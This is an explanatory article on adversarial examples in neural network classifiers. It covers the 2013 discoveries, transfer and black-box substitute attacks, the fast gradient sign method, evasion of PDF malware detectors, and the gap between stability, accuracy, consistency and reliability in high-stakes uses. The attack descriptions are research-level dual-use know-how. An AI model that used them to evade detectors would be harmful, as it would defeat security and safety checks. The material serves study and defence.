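# Are neural network decisions stable enough to be trusted in high-stakes use?

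## How small changes to an input were found to overturn a network's decision

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function gives the right output for most of them. Organisations use such networks to sort photographs, medical scans, loan applications and computer files into categories, and act on the results. In 2013 researchers reported that a network that did well on ordinary photographs gave wrong answers when they altered photographs it had classified correctly, even though the eye could hardly see the changes. Researchers call an input an adversarial example if someone has deliberately made a small change to it that causes a network to decide wrongly but would not change a person's judgement.

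The finding matters most where someone could lose their life, liberty or money because of an error. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, lists passport control, interpreting medical scans and automated driving among the uses where a fooled network could have serious consequences. The existence of these inputs does not settle whether a network can still be reliable enough for such work.

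### From scores to decisions

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the brightness of red, green and blue). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which programmers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The network turns this list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the decision. Many networks end with a step called the softmax, which converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, or as the network's confidence. The softmax doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so it doesn't change the decision.

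A classifier can choose between two classes using a single score, picking class A if the score is zero or above and class B otherwise. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, computes this score as w·x + b. It multiplies each value in the input x by its own weight in w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A deep network stacks many layers of such weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each.

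A classifier's scores change gradually as an image changes, but its decision switches abruptly. Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which the classifier divides into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is where regions with different labels meet, so a small change to an image near it can change the label. For a linear classifier, the boundary is flat and easy to calculate. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that there is currently no closed formula for the regions of most networks used in practice. Researchers therefore have to search for the boundary.

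To say how short a step is, they need a measure of size. The perturbation is the difference r between the altered input and the original, itself a list of n numbers, and two measures dominate the literature:

- the 2-norm, √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²), which is ordinary straight-line distance
- the maximum norm, the largest single change among r₁ to rₙ, ignoring its sign

The maximum norm and the 2-norm can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Raising or lowering all 150,528 values by 1/255, one step on the usual 8-bit brightness scale, gives a maximum norm of about 0.004 and a 2-norm of about 1.5. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both, so the first change is smaller by the maximum norm but larger by the 2-norm. Neither measure matches human perception well. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the maximum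 norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, since it gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the whole picture.

Once researchers have chosen a norm, they can set a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which is the largest perturbation they allow. The most common budget for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images in ten classes, is 8/255 in the maximum norm, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

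### The 2013 experiments

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Most people in the field assumed that if a network classifies an image correctly, it will also correctly classify anything very close to that image. To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest perturbation r, measured by its 2-norm, that makes the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

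Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution by minimising c·|r| + loss(x + r, l). The loss is a number that falls as the network comes to favour label l, and c controls how heavily larger perturbations are penalised. They tried different values of c to find a perturbation just large enough to produce label l. The search relies on the gradient, which gives the loss's response to a small change in each pixel. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights instead of the picture.

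The search succeeded for every network the team studied and every image they tried. One of the networks was AlexNet, which had drawn wide attention in 2012 for its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The paper shows randomly chosen photographs beside their altered versions, and AlexNet labelled all the altered ones "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, measured as the 2-norm divided by √n. This is the typical change per pixel value, and it is less than two steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The same search also worked against a car detector that the team built on top of a much larger network with about a billion weights.

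The team ran a more systematic test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. A small network with two hidden layers of 200 units each misread only 1.54% of new digits, but an average distortion of 0.065 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some fifteen times larger, left the digits barely readable to a person, yet the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. The network tolerated large disturbances in nearly every direction but failed on small ones in a few particular directions, so a developer who tests only with random noise will miss these failures.

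Plain linear classifiers were no more stable. One of them, with a test error of 7.4%, fell to 0% accuracy at a distortion of 0.062. Forcing its weights to stay very small raised the distortion needed to do this to 0.14, but also raised the test error to 20%.

### The same inputs fool other networks

To test whether these perturbations were specific to a particular training run, Szegedy and colleagues fed the digits altered for one network to others of different design. A network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered for the 200-unit network, which misclassified 6.6% of the digits altered for the 100-unit network. Neither network made any mistakes on the unaltered digits or on the same digits with added noise of standard deviation 0.1.

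In a stricter test, the team also changed the training data, splitting the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different designs, on the first half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the second. They then altered test digits to fool one network and measured another's errors on them, first with the perturbations at their original size and then enlarged to 0.1.

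| Digits altered to fool | Errors measured on | Original size (about 0.06) | Enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | C (second half) | 5.9% | 43% |
| B (first half) | C (second half) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C (second half) | A (first half) | 8.2% | 27% |
| C (second half) | B (first half) | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise only | A, B and C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

At the original size, the perturbations have a modest effect, a few percentage points above that of noise. This is expected, because a perturbation that moves an image just across one network's boundary may not move it across another's. The enlarged perturbations give stronger evidence that networks trained on entirely separate images have weaknesses in common, which rules out the idea that each network has only its own random flaws.

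Transfer also matters for practical attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the weights, but if perturbations transfer, the attacker can train a substitute network, compute a perturbation on it, and use that perturbation against the real target.

### An independent discovery in computer security

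Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), a group working on security, had arrived at much the same attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which studied how well learned malware detectors withstand people who try to evade them. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes the two discoveries as concurrent, since the security paper appeared earlier in 2013 but a 2012 e-mail already mentions Szegedy's work. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the first adversarial examples to earlier attacks on linear spam filters.

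Szegedy's team chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Biggio and colleagues instead set a limit on the size of the change and lowered the detector's score as far as they could within it. They also specified what the attacker wants, knows and can alter. A statement of what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the network is now called a threat model, and claims about resistance to attack mean little without one. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, still sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

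The main test used detectors of malicious PDF files that counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file's structure. Removing content could break the file, so attackers in the test could only add keywords. A linear detector almost always classified a malicious file as harmless after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers who did not have the detector and trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse.

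Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool because their score is nearly flat far from the boundary, so the search had no useful gradient to follow. When the team added a term that drew the altered file towards typical harmless ones, the search worked on the networks as well, which showed that their apparent resistance had come from a flaw in the attack.

### The linear explanation

Szegedy's team had suspected that deep networks were vulnerable to small input changes because they are extremely non-linear. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable instead because they behave too much like linear classifiers.

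Their argument begins with the linear score. If the attacker adds a perturbation r to the input x, the score changes by w·r, the sum of each weight times the change in its input. Suppose each input can change by at most ε (a limit in the maximum norm). To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker moves every input by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Reversing these changes lowers the score by the same amount. Because all the terms in the sum have the same sign, n inputs with weights of average size m give a total shift of ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays fixed.

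Suppose a linear classifier takes the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, each weight has size 0.01, and the attacker may change each value by 1/255. The worst-case shift is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

Now let the changes have the same size but random signs. Most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The ratio between the two is √n, here about 388. A photograph with a score of 3 has a confidence of 95% under the usual conversion for two classes. The random change leaves the confidence at 95%, while the worst-case change lowers the score to −2.9 and the confidence to 5%, even though no value in the picture moves by more than one step of brightness. The digits had shown the same pattern, with heavy noise doing less harm than a faint but well-aimed perturbation.

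Many common deep networks, though nonlinear overall, are close to linear over short distances, because that makes them easier to train. Based on this, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and shifts every input value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. On digits with ε = 0.25, which visibly alters the images but leaves them legible to people, this single step caused a network to misread 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On ImageNet, an imperceptible step of 0.007 changed a large network's decision on the photograph they show. That a single step works so often is fair evidence that networks are nearly linear over such distances. The method also needs so little computation that it made training on such inputs practical.

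The linear view could also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. A perturbation's effect depends on its direction, and networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer in 84.6% of cases.

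Tanay and Griffin objected that although the shift grows with the number of inputs, the score grows too, so the ratio between them stays the same. In the worked example, whether this objection holds depends on the weights. A shift of 5.9 overwhelms a typical score of around 2 if the signs of the weights bear no relation to the picture, but it makes little difference if the weights line up with the picture, because the score can then reach several hundred. Linearity and many inputs are therefore not enough by themselves to let a small change overturn a decision. Tanay and Griffin demonstrated this with images whose right half is either black or white and whose left half is noise. A linear classifier separates them perfectly, and the only way to change its answer is to turn the right half visibly grey. They also enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and found that a linear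 classifier needed perturbations just as visible as before.

Image size does seem to matter for deep networks applied to photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, attacked the same images at a range of resolutions and found that the distortion needed to change a network's decision fell steadily as resolution rose. They leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the data or in the design of the networks. Researchers are still proposing other explanations. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show in small artificial networks that the vulnerability can arise when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so that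 a change aimed at one concept disturbs another. According to Salvatore and colleagues, researchers have reached no consensus.

### The puzzle of 2013

At the end of their paper, Szegedy and colleagues asked how networks that generalise well could also be fooled by tiny changes to an image. Their experiments had raised this question but could not answer it. The networks scored well on test sets, which measure how accurately they classify new images. Yet virtually every test image had another very close to it that looked the same to a person and that the network got wrong.

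They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but dense, like the rational numbers (fractions such as 1/2). Every interval on the number line, however narrow, contains rational numbers, but a number drawn at random from it has probability zero of being rational because irrational numbers vastly outnumber rational ones. If adversarial examples lie among images in this way, a test set will practically never include one, while an attacker who searches near any image will find one.

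Tanay and Griffin made the analogy exact with a hypothetical classifier that has to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. It scores 100% on a test set of randomly drawn numbers, yet every test number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. A classifier can therefore, in principle, be perfectly accurate and completely unstable. Tanay and Griffin point out that the example does not explain why training would ever produce such a strange rule.

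Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea that these inputs are finely scattered, like fractions on the number line. When they moved an image step by step along the harmful direction, the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches, and isolated points would be unlikely to fool several networks at once. This evidence counts against the guess that such inputs are "dense", but they could still be "rare", since a broad region may contain almost none of the images that cameras produce. Szegedy and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs appear, and left the question to future research.

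## Stability, correctness, consistency and reliability

The networks of 2013 classified new images accurately, but a small change to almost any of those images could change the decision, so accuracy and stability must be separate properties. Consistency and reliability also matter for high-stakes use. A network is consistent if it gives equivalent cases the same decision, and reliable if it rarely fails under the conditions in which people use it. A network can do well on one of these four properties and badly on another, although everyday speech doesn't distinguish between them.

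### Stability and correctness

A decision is stable at an input x, within a budget ε, if no permitted perturbation changes it. Write f(x) for the decision. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with provable stability, give the condition as

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

This condition does not require the decision to be correct. If a network labels a malignant mole "harmless" by a wide margin, it may label every nearby image "harmless" too. A certificate, which is a mathematical proof that a decision cannot change within some radius, would then prove that the network makes the same error on every image within that radius.

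Correctness compares the decision with the true label y and requires f(x) = y. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that meet this requirement. Robust accuracy demands correctness and stability together:

robust accuracy at ε = probability that f(X) = Y and f is stable at X within ε,

where X is an input drawn at random and Y is its correct label. At ε = 0 this equals clean accuracy, and it can only stay level or fall as ε grows. Researchers can seldom compute it exactly, because they would have to rule out every perturbation in the budget. An attack that finds nothing may have missed something, so attacks give an estimate that is too high or just right. Certificates bound the figure from below.

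A classifier that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly stable but useless, although its accuracy can look respectable when one answer is much more common than the other. RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, comes close to this. It is a statistical model, not a neural network, and it estimates whether prisoners will return to prison within five years of release. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports that 29% of 1,881 people released in 2019 returned. RisCanvi's predictions were correct for 71.5% of the whole group, compared with 71% if it had predicted that nobody would return, and it missed 84.3% of those who did.

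### Where a classifier has to switch

Any classifier that gives more than one answer is unstable for some inputs, and better training can only change which ones. If a classifier labels one scan "disease" and another "no disease", and the first is turned into the second by changing one pixel value by one brightness step at a time, the label must change at some step. The images just before and after that step get different labels, even though nobody could see the difference between them.

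A small change in the input should sometimes change the decision. Suppose a clinic recalls every patient with a lung nodule of 6 mm or more. A slightly fainter edge may make a nodule measure 5.9 mm instead of 6.1 mm, which should change the decision. Suppose also that perturbations within the budget can shift the measured size by up to 0.2 mm, and that 4% of nodules measure between 5.8 and 6.2 mm. A classifier that applied the clinic's rule perfectly would have a clean accuracy of 100% but a robust accuracy of about 96%. The difference comes from borderline cases, on which two radiologists might also disagree.

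Neural networks are criticized for changing their decisions in clear cases, not borderline ones. For example, a network might stop detecting a 20 mm nodule after an invisible change to the image, even though no competent person would doubt that the nodule is there. The formula for stability doesn't distinguish this from a borderline case, because it contains only a distance and a decision. Whoever chooses ε therefore has to make sure that changes of that size don't alter the right answer.

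If ε is too large, a stable decision can be wrong, because a change within that limit can alter the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes to images that altered the class people saw in them. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples kept their old answer, including some with a proof of stability for changes of that size. The proofs were valid, but the answer they guaranteed was now wrong. The team also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse on these images. A high stability score is therefore a good sign only if ε is small enough for the task.

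### Reliability in use

Engineers had a definition of reliability long before neural networks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, carry it over to AI: a system is reliable if it performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. In numbers, this is a probability of failure per use or per hour. The figure depends on which inputs arrive and how often, a probability distribution that engineers call the operational profile. If the inputs fall into k kinds, then

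probability of failure per use = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₖuₖ,

where pᵢ is the share of uses that involve kind i and uᵢ is the failure rate on that kind.

Suppose a network fails on 0.1% of sharp scans and 10% of blurred ones. If 1% of the scans in a test set are blurred, it fails on about 0.2% of them overall. On a ward with a portable scanner, where 30% of scans are blurred, the same network fails on about 3.1%. The number of errors per hour also depends on how often the network is used. A camera system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so if it makes one error per million decisions, it makes an error about every 28 hours.

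Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, build their estimate the same way but on a much finer scale. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how consistently the network gives the right answer within each cell, and weight the cells by the operational profile. Instability lowers reliability because each region of wrong answers adds to the failure rate in proportion to how often real inputs land in it.

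A network can be almost always right and still have an error close to a typical input. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew random points from two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 inside another of radius 1.3, and trained a network on 50 million of them to tell which sphere a point lay on. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points. The team then searched along the surface of the inner sphere, so that every altered point still belonged to it, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network is extremely reliable on randomly sampled points, yet hardly any of its decisions is stable if a point can move by up to, say, 0.3. The spheres are artificial, and the same search found no errors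 below 100 dimensions, so the experiment proves that high reliability and instability can occur together but doesn't show how common this is among real images.

### What trust adds

A hospital trusts a network when it acts on the network's output without checking each scan. To justify that trust, it needs both a low failure rate and grounds for believing the figure. Pan and colleagues require any reliability claim to define failure, describe the conditions it covers, and provide documented evidence. They add that the evidence is no longer valid if the model, the data or the conditions change materially, so a hospital that installs a new scanner or an updated network has to test again.

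*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "reliability" to cover not only how often a system fails but also whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail and how severe its failures are. If two networks each err once in a thousand scans, but only one flags its doubtful cases for a doctor, that one deserves more trust. Patients also care whether the decision about them would have been the same if the developer had trained the network again, which no average can show.

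### Consistency between equally accurate copies

Inputs that are equivalent for the purpose should get the same decision, even if they are far apart as measured by a norm. Moving a scan ten pixels to the left changes thousands of pixel values but nothing that matters to a doctor. Consistency also covers agreement between repeated runs, between rewordings of the same input (a particular difficulty for language models), and between retrained copies of a network, which receive identical input and differ only in their weights.

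Retraining a network changes its weights because they start at random values and the computer takes the examples in random order, both governed by a number called the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. They tested networks for photographs, medical images, text and health records under conditions unlike those of training, such as distorted pictures. Copies that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed performed differently under these conditions, even though they had done equally well on held-out data, so a developer could not have used that data to choose between them.

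Copies can also disagree about individuals under familiar conditions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with 100 people and two features, with 25 people for each combination of having or lacking them. The right answer is "yes" for people with exactly one feature. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four groups right, for an accuracy of 75%. Four classifiers do this, each getting a different group wrong. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and whichever one is used, each of the 100 people would get a different decision from at least one of the other three.

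The effect was smaller on real data but still large. Marx and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the records of 5,380 American defendants to predict who would be arrested again. They found a classifier that reversed 17% of the most accurate one's decisions, even though their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. For 44% of the people, at least one classifier within that margin disagreed with the most accurate one.

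Accuracy limits how often two classifiers can disagree. When there are only two possible answers, they disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two networks that each err on 1% of cases can differ on at most 2%. The best classifier for rearrest erred on about a third of cases, which allowed much more disagreement. Multiplicity is therefore mainly a problem for hard predictions, but many high-stakes decisions depend on them.

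In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) simulated patients whose true risk they knew, trained each kind of model 100 times on fresh samples of 500 patients, and compared the 100 predictions for each person in a fixed test group. Average accuracy was between 72% and 74% for every kind of model. But for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of a two-layer neural network's predictions spanned 49 percentage points, compared with 26 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model. With 5,000 training patients, the spans shrank to about 15 and 8 points.

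When the team kept the 500 training patients fixed and changed only the seed, the network's predictions for such patients spanned about 14 points. Logistic regression with a deterministic fitting method gave identical predictions every time. Miller and Blume describe the seed's effect as comparable to that of new data. At this training size, the seed's effect was less than a third as large, but it is harder to defend because the seed contains no information about any patient.

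Predictions can vary widely without changing what happens to the patient. In records from a trial of heart attack treatments, Miller and Blume used a decision threshold of 7% risk of death within 30 days. The networks' predictions varied most for patients far above the threshold, whom nearly every copy classed as high-risk. Decisions flipped mostly for patients near it. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of model on 6,087 patients with suspected leg clots, using a threshold of 2%. For one patient, one form of logistic regression predicted a risk of 2.8%, above the threshold, while another predicted 1.1% and a neural network 1.2%, both below it. All three models were equally good at ranking patients by risk.

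When a hospital can help only a few people, its capacity sets the risk threshold. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, trained the same network ten times on the same hospital records to predict emergency admissions. Overall performance scores barely changed, but the lists of highest-risk patients differed from run to run, especially when the lists were short. Averaging the outputs of ten networks removed much of this inconsistency and made the rankings more consistent than those of logistic regression, but it required ten times as much training.

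Models with similar accuracy can also agree in most cases. Singh and Castillo built 78 similarly accurate models of reoffending and found that two picked at random agreed about a random prisoner 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of prisoners, and most disagreements were close to the decision boundary. The models were simple scoring systems with extra constraints, such as a rule that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a person's score. Singh and Castillo suggest that this may have helped the models agree. Their finding may not hold for large networks without such constraints.

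Disagreement between models can serve as a warning if it occurs mainly where the evidence is weak. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of equally good models that give the minority prediction. It ranges from 0 when all the models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. They tested it on artificial data in which half the points came from a region where both labels were equally common, so no model could do better than guessing there. Models trained on one fixed dataset mostly agreed in that region, so the conflict ratio failed to show the uncertainty. Training the models on resampled data revealed most of it. Agreement between models trained on the same data is therefore weak evidence that a decision is sound. The European Union's AI Act requires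 high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust and to perform consistently, and Frohnapfel and colleagues read it as calling for information about performance on specific persons as well as on average.

### Four toy classifiers

Suppose four classifiers sort chest scans into "disease" and "no disease". Half the scans in the test set show disease, but in the clinic only 100 of every 1,000 do. All the numbers are invented.

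| Classifier | Stable within ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Two retrained copies agree | Wrong decisions per 1,000 uses | Of these, missed disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (always "no disease") | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Brittle | 2% | 99% | 2% | 99% | 10 | 1 |
| Coarse | 95% | 80% | 78% | 98% | 280 | 10 |
| Seed-dependent | 85% | 90% | 80% | 82% | 52 | 16 |

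The coarse classifier detects 90% of disease and clears 70% of healthy patients, so its accuracy on the balanced test set is 80%. In the clinic, healthy patients outnumber ill ones nine to one, so it raises 270 false alarms per 1,000 scans. The constant classifier makes fewer wrong decisions overall, although it never detects disease. The coarse classifier is better if only missed disease counts as failure, so a reliability figure means little without a definition of failure.

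The seed-dependent classifier is wrong about 5% of the clinic's patients, but that error rate does not show that a retrained copy would reverse 18% of its decisions on the test set. The brittle classifier has the fewest failures by either count and by far the worst stability. Its rate of ten failures per 1,000 is for scans as the clinic's patients and machines produce them. Someone who could perturb the scans within the budget would change the operational profile, and could make the classifier fail on 98% of the test set.

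## The argument that instability makes network decisions untrustworthy

The brittle classifier would make few mistakes in the clinic for as long as nobody tampered with its scans. A hospital might rely on it for that reason. It might also refuse, because nearly every correct decision the classifier makes has a wrong one right beside it. The argument for refusing has four premises:

1. Near almost every input that a network decides correctly lies another that people judge the same way and the network decides differently.
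2. A decision that turns on irrelevant differences does not track what makes it correct.
3. High-stakes use requires decisions that track what makes them correct, or at least a known limit on their failures.
4. Test accuracy neither reveals these failures nor limits them.

Therefore, people should not trust a network's decisions in high-stakes use.

A decision tracks what makes it correct if it would change whenever the right answer changed and otherwise stay the same. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a shadow on the lung is tracking the disease. If the doctor relied instead on the ward name printed on the film, the diagnosis would not track the disease, even if most patients on that ward had pneumonia.

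### Altered images that people misread too

Premise 1 has wide experimental support. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, and Bastounis and colleagues write that the weakness seems to affect almost any image and all convolutional networks, a common type that scans an image with small filters. But part of the premise is that people would judge the altered image as they did the original, and for several years researchers mostly took this for granted.

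Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested adversarial pictures on 38 people. Perturbations that fool many networks tend to transfer to new ones, so the team computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once. They also put a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. They changed each pixel by at most 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is enough to notice but too little to change what a person with time to look would call the picture. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and the person pressed a button to choose between two answers, such as "cat" or "dog".

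To check whether the perturbations caused mistakes simply by making pictures harder to see, the team turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them. Two networks held back for testing changed their decisions on fewer than 1.5% of pictures with the flipped perturbations, while the upright ones fooled them 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 scored lower with them than with the flipped ones. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance.

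In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and cut the budget to between 2 and 16 steps. In one experiment, nearly 400 people saw two copies of the same picture side by side, one perturbed towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the one that looked more like a cat. At 2 steps, they chose the copy perturbed towards the category in the question on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that copy on 85.3%. The bias in people grew with the budget, but when they were asked what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps. The two-point bias is evidence that people are sensitive to these patterns, but it is far from overturning their judgement of what a picture shows.

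Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects on people when the perturbations came from networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images whose perturbations are recalculated throughout to fool the network's current version. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With perturbations limited to 30 in the 2-norm, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the team aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds made little difference. Perturbations of the same size from ordinary networks barely affected anyone.

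A 2-norm of 30 on a picture with 150,528 values means a typical change of 30/√150,528, or about 0.077, per value. That is about 20 brightness steps, roughly twelve times the distortion that made AlexNet classify pictures as ostriches.

None of this refutes premise 1, which requires only that each input have one nearby altered copy that changes the network's answer but not people's. Such copies are plentiful for ordinary networks. If people and a network both change their answer, the picture may now show something else, and the network may be right to change. The experiments do weaken the contrast, often drawn alongside the premise, between steady human judgement and unsteady networks. If the existence of a nearby image with a different answer ruled out trusting a network, it would also rule out trusting a person who has only a moment to look.

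Networks differ from people partly in degree, since ordinary networks fail at much smaller perturbations. Adversarial training narrows this gap. Gaziv and colleagues found that the perturbations needed to mislead people were only about twice as strong as those needed to mislead the adversarially trained networks in the study. Networks are also easier to attack in practice, because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain.

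People also differ from one another in how they judge images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that pictures generated along networks' decision boundaries will look different to different people. If so, people may not share a single judgement of such a picture that an altered copy could preserve. Premise 1 is therefore safest when the image is clear and the permitted alteration is small.

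### Whether the differences are irrelevant

Premise 2 is easy to apply if a perturbation is only noise, since noise has no bearing on whether a photograph shows a dog. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it is more than noise. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see but that correlate with the class, and networks learn these patterns because ordinary training rewards only accuracy.

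They call any number computed from an image a feature, such as a score for how furry the thing in it looks. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the feature f averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) > 0,

which means that it tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has changed every image x, within the budget, to push the feature against the label:

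average of the lowest value of y·f(x + r) over all permitted r > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is useful but non-robust. It helps with ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its meaning.

To show that such features exist, the team built a training set in which they were almost the only guide to the label. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked one of the ten classes at random, perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. They limited the perturbation to 0.5 in the 2-norm, or about two brightness steps per value. A person looking through the collection would see dogs labelled "ship" and frogs labelled "truck". The team trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. With ImageNet photographs sorted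 into nine classes, the same procedure gave 87.9%.

Visible features might have helped slightly, because the perturbation could have made a dog look a little like a ship. A second version of the experiment addressed this by giving every image of a class the label of the next class on the list. The visible features then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would have done worse than guessing on ordinary images. The networks trained this way still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet photographs. These figures are hard to explain unless the perturbations carry real information about the classes.

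The team also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the two produced nearly the same activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. The rebuilt image kept the features that this network used and few others. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images with standard training. As a control, they did the same with images rebuilt from the features of an ordinarily trained network.

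| Training images (CIFAR-10) | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's features | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

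Ordinary training produced a partly stable network once the data had changed, so the training method alone does not cause the instability. But at the larger budget, the network trained on the rebuilt images reached less than a third of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, so the data does not fully explain the instability either.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features may not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary images, which suggests that those examples were simply errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether patterns extracted from networks trained on labelled images should count as real, useful features.

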